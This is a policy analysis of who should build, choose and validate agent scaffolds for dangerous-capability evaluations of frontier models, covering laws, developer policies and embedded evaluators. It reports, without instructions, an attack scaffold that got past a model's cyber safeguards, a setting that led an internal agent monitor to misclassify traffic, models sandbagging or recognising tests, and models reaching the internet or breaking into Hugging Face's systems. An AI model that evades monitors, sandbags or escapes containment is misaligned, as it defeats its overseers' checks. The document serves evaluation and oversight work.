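The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would make it simpler to compensate someone harmed by a model. But if the rule covered outside tests without exception, Anthropic could have to pay for harm from an incident like AISI's in July, which AISI made possible by choosing to leave internet access open. Developers would then have a strong reason to insist on controlling evaluators' scaffolds and environments.

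Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. The White House has moved faster, and its task force on advanced AI, SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor hired on such short notice will have little time to build and tune a scaffold, and may use the developer's instead.

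### Voluntary standards

Technical standards could fill in details that laws leave out, but the available ones contain little on agent scaffolds. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, described NIST AI 800-2 as CAISI's draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations, recently released for public comment (NIST, 2026). The July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still links to the initial public draft.

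That guide takes three test-design principles from NIST's draft: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and cost should stay under control. These principles can favor different scaffolds, since a simple shared loop is cheap and makes results comparable but may not resemble real use.

The International Network left tests of agents out of the guide, citing scaffold design as one reason. It refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, METR's example protocol and two academic papers. AISI reported that the Network's members discussed open questions about evaluating agents at the Seoul meeting that coincided with the guide's completion. The guide also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so it doesn't help anyone decide what a score from a weak scaffold means for a danger threshold.

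The guide's advice on keeping records would still be valuable for scaffolds. It recommends that evaluators who improve a test over successive runs record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader could use this log to check whether the score had levelled off or was still rising after the last change to the scaffold. The log would supply much of the information that Martino Lena finds missing from developers' reports.

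A more general international standard is unlikely to go further. NIST has outlined a preliminary draft on testing and evaluating AI, but expects it to avoid specific recommendations on methods because the methods are changing so quickly. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 addresses the minimum working conditions evaluators need, but an evaluator can have good working conditions and still run a weak scaffold.

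### Which party holds which duty

None of the provisions described here requires any party to supply a scaffold. The table lists whoever runs a test as choosing the scaffold, except under the EU Code. The Code requires the developer to ensure that elicitation is strong, but it doesn't specify who chooses the scaffold in an outside test. A dash marks a duty that these provisions don't clearly assign. "Evaluator" includes the licensed verifiers in the American bills.

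| Instrument | Supplying | Choosing | Maintaining | Validating | Disclosing | Paying | Answering for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | — | — | — | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| AI Act, Article 92 | — | Public body | — | — | — | — | — |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, publication duties | — | — | — | — | Developer | — | — |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | — | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Developer and evaluator | Developer, by implication | Evaluator |
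| MONITOR Act | — | Evaluator | — | — | — | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | — | Public body | — | — | — | — | Developer, for harm to third parties |
| International Network guide, non-agent tests | — | Evaluator | — | Evaluator | Evaluator | — | — |

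## The case for the developer supplying the scaffold

No law or code requires anyone to supply a scaffold, so developers and evaluators have to settle the matter between themselves. The developer is the obvious candidate because it usually has a working scaffold before any outsider sees the model. The argument for making it the supplier has four premises:

- The developer knows best how its model uses tools and long conversations.
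- Many misusers will work through the developer's own agent products.
- The developer can maintain a scaffold more cheaply than anyone else.
- A company that profits from releasing a model should bear the burden of showing that the release is safe.

OpenAI already acts on part of this argument. In its May 2026 playbook, it said it was giving evaluators specific guidance on maximum elicitation. It also asked evaluators who test capabilities to treat Codex as a "common floor" for its models. They may use other scaffolds, but OpenAI asks them to run at least a baseline through the product customers are likely to use, not only through a stripped-down connection to the model.

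### Knowledge of the model

A developer's engineers know which tools and message formats the model was trained on. Published results give uneven support to the idea that this knowledge helps. Codex nearly doubled GPT-5.4's score on CORE-Bench, but Claude Code didn't help Claude Opus 4.6, and METR found no clear advantage in either product.

The developer may know less than outside testers about the danger it is testing for. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, acknowledges that outside testers may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas. In AISI's test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI supplied a good general tool, Codex, and AISI's experts used it to build their own attack scaffold. The scaffold inserted a reusable pattern for getting past the safeguards and kept it in place from turn to turn. A rule confining AISI to Codex as shipped would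 have weakened the test.

A company that knows its model well also won't necessarily put the most effort into eliciting its capabilities. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google accepts that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, so it says its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect other groups to do significantly more work than it does. So Google doesn't assume that its own elicitation will be the strongest for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

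Developers can share much of what they know about a model without sharing their software. An evaluator who learns which tool formats suit a model can add them to its own scaffold, and OpenAI's elicitation guidance could provide this kind of information. The developer's knowledge is therefore a good reason to make it share what it knows, but a weaker reason to make evaluators use its code.

### Where misusers are likely to work

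OpenAI justifies the Codex floor by referring to users in general, not misusers, and gives no figures for either group. The premise is plausible for people with little skill. Someone who wants help breaking into a network will probably install an existing coding agent before writing a control loop. If the model can do serious damage in that product, an evaluator can show that it is dangerous without assuming a sophisticated attacker.

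Skilled groups have reasons to work outside the developer's product, where they can remove instructions written for ordinary customers, add specialist tools and combine several models. A group that stole the model's weights would need a scaffold that didn't depend on the developer's servers. A low score in the developer's product is therefore weak evidence of what a capable team could do, although a high score does show danger.

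The product's settings matter too. An evaluator could truthfully say it used Codex even after switching off the note-keeping option that customers can use on long tasks.

### Maintenance and the burden of proof

A developer already pays engineers to keep its product's scaffold working, so giving evaluators a copy costs little. It also learns about changes to its own interface before anyone else. But the evaluator still has to connect the scaffold to its tasks, record the runs and grade the results. If four evaluators each test models from three developers, and each developer supplies its own scaffold, the evaluators have to build 12 connections in total unless everyone agrees on a common interface.

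Developers also schedule product updates around their customers. An update midway through a test could make the early and late results incomparable, so the evaluator needs a frozen copy, which won't include later fixes. Codex is easier to handle than a closed product because its code is open, so evaluators can freeze or fix it themselves.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) supports the premise that the burden of proof falls on developers. It sets out what the company thinks the whole industry should do at each danger threshold, and in every case "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic thinks this would probably work best if third parties decided which arguments are adequate.

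Putting the burden of proof on the developer separates producing the evidence from judging it. The developer can pay for the tests, supply a scaffold and lend its engineers while someone else decides whether the scaffold was good enough. This burden also means that if nobody can tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a weak scaffold, the developer hasn't yet shown that the model is safe.

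### What developers promise about elicitation

Google says that in its evaluations it will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems that people will probably build with the model, given the threats Google has identified. It also sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. But Google decides which scaffold is appropriate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers this version of the framework an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

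Anthropic's commitments have become less specific. According to its policy's changelog, the early testing method included details such as using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, because specific methods can become outdated. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the July version contains no explicit elicitation requirement. Instead, Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations.

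An outsider with access to the accounts could check whether a company had spent 1% of its compute on elicitation, but "significant effort" is much harder to check. However, Anthropic now commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with the evaluations it relied on, and these reports could show how much effort it put into elicitation.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, but doesn't discuss the details of OpenAI's capability evaluations, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch. This position may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

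A system card can show where the quality of the scaffold matters most. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and reports that none reaches High in AI self-improvement. A better scaffold could overturn the self-improvement finding, but it wouldn't change the other two ratings unless it raised a model to the next level, Critical.

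Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, scored twelve such frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. OpenAI scored 90% for justifying that its elicitation methods were comprehensive, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% each, and five companies scored zero. This fits METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which found elicitation in seven companies' policies. Companies did worse at tracking outside changes, such as the falling cost of elicitation, with ten of the twelve scoring 10% or less.

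These scores are for written commitments, and a company with a good policy can still run a bad scaffold. The scores also predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's documents. Anthropic got its 75% partly for acknowledging that elicitation should match realistic attackers, so its current text might well score lower.

### The developer gains from a low score

Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the danger thresholds counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. A high score can raise the developer's costs. When Astra was nearing OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, Constantin reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead.

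This incentive can affect the result even if the developer doesn't cheat. Its engineers can stop improving the scaffold once the model scores comfortably below the threshold, even though they would have kept going if a customer had complained about the same performance. OpenAI says outside assessors provide protection against "self-confirmation". An assessor who uses only the developer's scaffold gives up part of that protection.

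Astra is also good evidence that developers don't always hide danger. OpenAI first said that the model might reach the Critical level, then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concluded that with the right tools and access the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, and the rating required OpenAI to put stronger safeguards in place.

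One honest result can't show how often companies get reassuring scores from weak scaffolds, because a company that does has nothing unusual to announce. The incentives are also mixed. A high danger rating advertises a powerful model, and a developer that reports a low one risks embarrassment if an outsider's scaffold later does much better. But that risk deters developers only if outsiders are free to publish their results. SaferAI rated twelve companies on whether they commit not to interfere with external evaluators' findings, and all twelve scored zero.

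### Models trained inside one scaffold

A developer may tune its models and its scaffold to each other. METR noted this about Codex, and the CORE-Bench team suspected the same of Claude Code. A model trained extensively with one set of tools will probably do better with them than with unfamiliar tools of the same quality.

A model's familiarity with its developer's scaffold is a reason to use that scaffold when testing a capability claim, since customers and misusers can get the same advantage. It is a problem when the evaluator wants to compare companies' models. OpenAI suggests Codex both as the minimum scaffold for its own models and as one possible shared scaffold for comparing coding agents. Suppose an OpenAI model scores 60% in Codex and a competitor's model scores 50%. The ten-point lead could come from a better model or from familiarity with Codex. If the competitor's model leads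 when both run in the competitor's scaffold, neither result settles which model is better.

Familiarity could also hide bad behavior. A model may have learned to ask before taking risky actions in the product where it was trained, but not in other scaffolds. If so, testing the model's tendencies in that product would give a reassuring result that didn't apply elsewhere. An evaluator can check for this by repeating part of the test in a second scaffold.

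### Hidden limits and trade secrets

A supplied scaffold may contain a time limit, an output cap or an instruction that the evaluator doesn't know about. Open code solves part of this problem by letting evaluators read, for example, the control loop and prompts in Codex. But they still can't see what happens on OpenAI's servers, such as when its interface compresses a long conversation.

Evaluators can negotiate the right to report such restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. A similar agreement for scaffolds would let an evaluator report that it couldn't inspect the memory system, so readers would know to treat a low score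 with caution. To find limits it hadn't noticed, the evaluator would still have to run some of the same tasks in another scaffold and read the transcripts where the supplied one did worse.

Even an evaluator who understands the scaffold may be unable to describe it because of trade secrets. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says that frontier assessments increasingly need to disclose the scaffold and the elicitation methods, but its playbook makes those details subject to security and confidentiality concerns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, reports that under OpenAI's September principles developers would also get time to fix findings before publication and could request redactions.

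Anthropic's rules for its risk reports offer a partial solution. The company may remove trade secrets from the public version, but it must acknowledge each redaction. If the report covers a model above the company's threshold for automated AI research, and the redactions would stop a reader from judging the conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see a version with almost nothing removed. The reviewer then publishes an opinion on the reasoning and whether the redactions were reasonable. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic.

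An evaluator could review a secret scaffold the same way, by inspecting it in confidence and publishing a judgement of its quality. One weakness is that Anthropic's own leaders and governing bodies decide whether a report is redacted heavily enough to require the review. Evaluators can give readers more concrete evidence by also running a public scaffold. If the model scores 40% with the public scaffold and 55% with the secret one, readers learn how much the secret methods matter without learning what they are.

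### What re-running the developer's set-up can establish

An evaluator who uses the developer's scaffold, tasks and settings is doing what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation. This means checking how the developer carried out its assessment and whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. The most direct form is replication, or rerunning the key tests with the same prompts and scoring. Evaluators usually focus on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. They may need a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original procedure, which the Forum says are often hard to get.

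Replication can expose a misreported score, a mistake in how the developer ran its own test, or a result that depends on small changes in the prompt's wording or in the setting for how random the model's answers are. But some disagreement is normal. If a model's true success rate with a given scaffold is 47%, a rerun on 100 independent tasks will give 50% or more about 30% of the time. An evaluator shouldn't conclude from one such rerun that the developer's original 47% was wrong.

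More reruns would measure the 47% more precisely, but they wouldn't show that the model could reach 60% with a better scaffold. If the scaffold has no compaction, the evaluator's long runs will end for the same reason the developer's did. Reading the test design, which the Forum calls methodology review, might reveal the missing feature, but it can't catch faults that appear only when the test runs.

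The Forum uses a separate term, robustness, for assessments in which outsiders apply their own methods. It suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, while models near or above one might benefit from both confirmation and robustness assessments. This is sensible if the developer knows how far the model is from the threshold. But a model that scores 30% with a poor scaffold looks far from a 50% threshold even if it would score 62% with a good one. Confirmation would then repeat the mistake, and nobody would see a reason to order a robustness assessment.

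### A minimum baseline compared with a compulsory scaffold

If evaluators must use the developer's scaffold and no other, every weakness in it lowers the reported score. With a minimum baseline, the evaluator also runs a scaffold of its own choice and judges the capability claim by the better result:

reported score = max(S_developer, S_evaluator)

Suppose the model scores 35% with the developer's scaffold and 48% with the evaluator's. An evaluator required to use the developer's scaffold would report 35%, but one that could treat it as a baseline would report the higher score, 48%. If the scores were reversed, the baseline would keep the evaluator's weaker scaffold from lowering the reported result. The evaluator should give both scaffolds the same budget and confirm a close result on new tasks, so that chance doesn't inflate the higher score.

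Using the developer's scaffold as a baseline therefore resolves most of the objections for capability tests. The developer gains little from weakening its scaffold if the evaluator has a good one, and a hidden limit in the developer's scaffold can't pull the reported score below the evaluator's own result. A model's familiarity with its developer's scaffold also helps evaluators see what it can do. Evaluators still can't use the baseline scores to rank models from different companies, because each baseline would use a different product.

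The remaining difficulty is time and money. If installing and running a baseline took three of METR's ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, only seven would be left for METR's own methods. A smaller organisation might run only the baseline, which would turn the minimum into a compulsory scaffold in practice. A developer that asks for a baseline should therefore pay for the extra runs and allow extra days for them.

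OpenAI acknowledges that a scaffold built for each task and model would be ideal for maximum elicitation, but calls this impractical for now. Codex may therefore be the strongest scaffold that some evaluators run. They need to report whether they tried others, because a low score with Codex alone is weak evidence that a model is safe.

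## The case for the evaluator building the scaffold

Evaluators who run only the developer's scaffold will repeat any mistake in it. If they also build their own, a dangerous model will look safe in both tests only if both scaffolds fail. Evaluators also see many companies' models, which could help them recognise a weak scaffold. And a developer can't easily tune a model to score low in a scaffold the developer has never seen. These reasons are all reasonable, but evaluators often lack the time, access or staff to build their own scaffold.

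### What an independent method adds

Methodological independence means that the evaluator decides how to test the model, including which scaffold to use. An evaluator that only reruns the developer's tests lacks this independence, even if it takes no money from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, recommends that auditors set their own metrics and criteria instead of just validating those the company chose.

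Still, a check can be useful without an independent method. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, it estimated the worst case by training the model to be dangerous, as a malicious user might. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the training process in response to their feedback.

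A separate method adds much more when the question is whether to trust a low score. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is above a danger threshold. A model above the threshold would still score low 20% of the time, because the developer's scaffold misses the ability, while a model below it always scores low. After one low score, the chance that the model is above the threshold is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

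If an evaluator reruns the same scaffold and the same fault produces another low score, the chance that the model has the ability stays at 8%. If the second low score comes from a different scaffold that misses the ability equally often, but independently, the chance falls to 1.7%.

### Shared software and shared faults

The 1.7% figure assumes that the two scaffolds' failures are unrelated. Scaffolds do fail in different places: Claude Opus 4.5 got the same CORE-Bench score with two of them, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. They can also fail for a common reason. If each scaffold misses the ability with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

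P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If q is 20%, both scaffolds miss 4% of the time when their failures are unrelated and 12% of the time when the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, the evaluator's low score reduces the chance that the model is dangerous only from 8% to about 5%.

Shared software is one likely source of correlation. METR has its own control loops, but since January 2026 it has run its tests on AISI's Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why Apollo Research gave up its own framework, which it had used for tens of thousands of test runs. After a three-month trial, Apollo decided that evaluators should work together on common problems such as secure sandboxing, and that shared software would make tests easier to exchange.

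Apollo had worried about losing control over the design and waiting longer for new features. But during the trial, AISI's developers often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and had many requested features working by the next morning.

METR, Apollo and AISI can each write their own prompts and loops in Inspect, so their scaffolds aren't identical. But a bug in how Inspect runs commands or shortens conversations could lower scores at all three, so agreement among their low scores may be weaker evidence than it appears. Sharing the software is probably still worthwhile, since more users will notice more bugs.

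### Experience with many models

Some evaluators have access to models from several competing companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. An evaluator with this access can notice when one company's model does unexpectedly badly. On the repaired CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 solved about half the tasks with CORE-Agent while Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them, a gap that would make a careful tester suspect the scaffold.

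But experience with many models doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will notice when its scaffold is holding one back. The HAL team built CORE-Agent to compare models from different companies, but it became clear how badly the scaffold was limiting Opus 4.5 only after an outsider ran the model with Claude Code. Trying a second scaffold revealed the problem more directly than testing more models had.

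Confidentiality also limits what an evaluator can reuse from its work with one company when testing another's models. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several developers could inadvertently carry knowledge from one developer to another. If METR learned at Anthropic that a certain memory format greatly improved long runs, it might not be free to use that format when testing an OpenAI model.

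### Models tuned to a known test

A developer that knew exactly how outsiders would test its model could train the model to do badly on that test. Training could also have a similar effect without any intent to cheat. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Evaluators can make their tests harder to game by changing the prompts, tools and control loop and keeping some of them private.

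A public scaffold offers less of this protection. AISI publishes the default prompt of its standard agent, so a model may have seen the prompt in training and may recognise that it is being tested. Even a new scaffold won't help if the model sandbags on a whole subject, such as viruses, regardless of its tools.

### Open competitions

An evaluator can have outsiders build some of the scaffolds. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, opened AI tracks at two hacking competitions and offered prizes. The competitors brought their own scaffolds, and the AI teams placed in the top 5% at one event and the top 10% at the other.

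Competitions work because only one team has to find a good method. If each of 20 teams independently has a 10% chance of finding a scaffold that brings out some ability, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The real figure would be lower, since many teams start from the same public tools. The organiser should also retest the winning scaffold on new tasks to rule out a lucky score.

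A developer can hardly give hundreds of strangers an unreleased model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, so competitions suit models that are already public. Competitions could show whether a released model has become more dangerous as scaffolds improved. But a competition to find the best attack scaffold also gives attackers better tools if the winners publish their work.

### Time, money and staff

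Apollo and AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't build a scaffold for the particular model, adapt their methods or rerun failed tests. They must rely on what already works, so an evaluator with a weak general-purpose scaffold may get better results with the developer's scaffold.

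Rate limits, which cap the tokens a tester can use per minute, can take up much of the time. Suppose an evaluator runs 78 cyber tasks five times each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, or up to 19.5 billion tokens in total. At 2 million tokens per minute, using all of them would take almost seven days without a break, and comparing three scaffolds would take about three weeks.

The computing cost is more manageable. AISI's attempts with that budget never cost more than $60, so these 390 attempts would cost at most $23,400 per scaffold. Skilled staff are harder to find. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that few organisations are qualified to review developers' internal systems. Those that do such reviews may have to move staff from testing models before release.

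Security concerns can also limit access. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. They later probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. A developer might reasonably hesitate to let an evaluator with weak security run a model without safeguards on the evaluator's own servers.

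Evaluators who build their own set-ups also become responsible for containing the model. OpenAI has reported several incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cyber tests run by outside evaluators, including AISI. A small team may struggle to improve its scaffold and check its containment at the same time.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

How much an evaluator can do with its own scaffold depends on what the developer shares. Charnock and colleagues define three cumulative access levels in their January 2026 taxonomy. The last column of the table lists the scaffold work that each level makes possible.

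| Level | Access to the model | Information about scaffolds | Scaffold work it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, raw reasoning, versions without refusals, safety filters on or off | System prompt, permissions and available tools | Build a scaffold and use the model's reasoning to find faults in it |
| AL2 | Further training, token probabilities, control over how the model selects tokens | Tool configurations and settings used when the model runs | Match the product's settings and train the model to use the evaluator's tools |
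| AL3 | Full access to the model's internal workings | Design of the developer's agent scaffold | Rebuild the developer's scaffold, look for weaknesses and test changes |

AL1 and AL2 include at least 20 business days for testing, and AL3 includes more. As of January, no company appeared to have given outsiders more than 20. AL2 adds token probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each piece of text. These can reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs for a precise estimate, which would help when time is short.

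Charnock and colleagues match the three levels to terms in the EU Code of Practice: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, so an evaluator with only AL1 access might have to meet that standard without being able to train the model or see how the developer configured its tools.

The taxonomy also puts the scaffold's design at the same level as the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues worry that sharing the design could expose trade secrets and help attackers. But access to the internal workings could let someone reconstruct parts of the model, which is a far more serious risk. A developer doesn't have to use the same level for everything, so it could share AL3 information about its scaffold, as OpenAI has with Codex, while keeping model access at AL1.

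### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators also get access to a developer's internal systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final model misses dangers that arise earlier, while the company is already using the model internally. In that case, the evaluator also needs to examine the company's own scaffold, and a copy built outside might not reproduce its faults.

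METR found such a fault in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report in their paper on embedded assessments that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, so Anthropic was much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

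A second visit showed how much the terms of access matter. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. They couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In the autumn, both companies began larger arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and can use internal tools. Four organisations agreed to narrower projects at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and OpenAI's own announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*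 (2026), describe the terms.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Tools and methods |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Can test versions of the model from the run and design its own elicitation experiments within agreed limits |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Gets tools and computing power for independent tests |
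| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behavior | Can use some of its own tools and tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Uses its own platform for analysing models' internal workings |

METR's staff at Anthropic can use internal tools, which presumably include some scaffolds. OpenAI lists source code among the resources it may share, so its assessors may be able to inspect a scaffold if they need it for their project. None of these terms expressly allows anyone to change an internal scaffold. But an evaluator would rarely need to change the original, since it could edit a copy and compare the results. METR's right to design elicitation experiments might cover such a comparison, if OpenAI agreed.

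Goodfire's project also goes beyond what outsiders could do in January, when Charnock and colleagues found that no outside evaluator had yet tried full access to a closed model's internal workings. But OpenAI's initial projects concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They don't replace tests of whether a new model crosses a threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and those tests still need a strong scaffold.

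### Scope and redaction

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but says they don't meet that promise, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's decisions.

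NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

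These restrictions matter for scaffolds because much of the useful knowledge about them isn't in the code. An OpenAI engineer might mention over lunch that a model's scores were still rising when the team stopped improving its scaffold. Apollo couldn't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

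Even when an evaluator has seen the evidence, redaction can keep it from readers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. For the same reason, Anthropic would probably redact details of a scaffold that made a model much better at research, so readers might learn that METR considered the scaffold strong without learning why.

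Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will get the full findings, but the public won't. Cotra's objection applies here: researchers haven't settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so outsiders need to see the evidence to work out better methods. If evaluators can't publish how a scaffold changed a result, other testers can't learn from it.

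### Independence with the developer's tools

An evaluator that relies on a developer's tools can still reach different conclusions. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

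Other ties could still weaken METR's judgement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social connections to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's disagreement with Anthropic shows that it can criticise its host, but one case can't show that it would do so if the stakes for Anthropic were higher.

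Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. An evaluator can borrow a laptop and an internal scaffold for one project and still meet that condition if it could run a credible test without them. It would have trouble meeting the condition if it had stopped maintaining its own software or moved all its engineers into the developer's office.

METR's staff might find faults in a scaffold that Anthropic gave them by reading its code and transcripts. But if Anthropic had a stronger scaffold and didn't mention it, METR's staff might never find out that it existed.

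Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit can justify, which are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3. AAL-1 is the best of current practice and relies more on what the company provides. AAL-2 uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. For now, an auditor can't be sure that the scaffold it received was the company's best.

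According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Outsiders can't easily repeat results from a company's internal scaffold, which is another reason to run some of the same tasks in a public one.

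## The case for a public body supplying or specifying the scaffold

Outsiders can rerun a test much more easily if anyone can download its scaffold, but someone has to write that scaffold and keep it working. The UK government already does this with AISI's Inspect, which METR, Apollo Research and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) all use.

A public body can take on any of four roles:

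- It can write a scaffold and give it away, as AISI does.
- It can pay others to write one, through contracts, grants or prizes.
- It can set a minimum standard for other people's scaffolds.
- It can run its own tests with a scaffold of its choice, much as bank regulators run their own models of a bank's losses.

Four premises support giving a public body some of this work. A public body doesn't profit from a model's release, it can use classified knowledge about attackers, and it can test a model even if the developer doesn't cooperate. One shared tool is also cheaper than many and makes results easier to compare. Each premise supports some of the roles better than others.

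### What Inspect supplies and what it leaves to users

AISI made Inspect open source in May 2024. Ian Hogarth, then AISI's chair, hoped it could be "a building block" for safety institutes, research organisations and universities, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*. The *Inspect* documentation lists built-in components for prompting, tool use, multi-turn conversations and grading by a model. AISI also publishes ready-made versions of most benchmarks that developers commonly report, partly because evaluators lack shared standards of measurement.

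Inspect also keeps the model's commands away from the software that controls the test. It runs outside the sandbox, the sealed-off computer where the agent works, and sends in each command the model requests. AISI helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt its sandboxing tools.

Inspect's users still make most of the decisions that determine the scaffold's strength. They choose the tools, the prompt and the budget, and they decide whether the standard agent is good enough for the claim they are testing. They can also add new elicitation techniques by installing other people's packages. Two evaluators could both truthfully report that they used Inspect, even if one ran the standard agent on a small budget and the other spent weeks tuning its own. In 2026, AISI added an Engineering Playbook describing the methods it has developed for its own tests, but evaluators still have to apply them.

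AISI supplies and maintains the shared software, Inspect, while the evaluator chooses and validates the set-up. Neither is clearly responsible for a fault in Inspect. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, so an evaluator would probably have no claim against AISI if a bug spoiled its results.

### One tool and one error

Four evaluators would need 12 connections to run separate scaffolds from three developers. With a common tool, each party connects once, for a total of seven connections. The saving grows with the number of parties and doesn't depend on who owns the tool. A public body has an advantage mainly because it can give the tool away without needing to make money from it.

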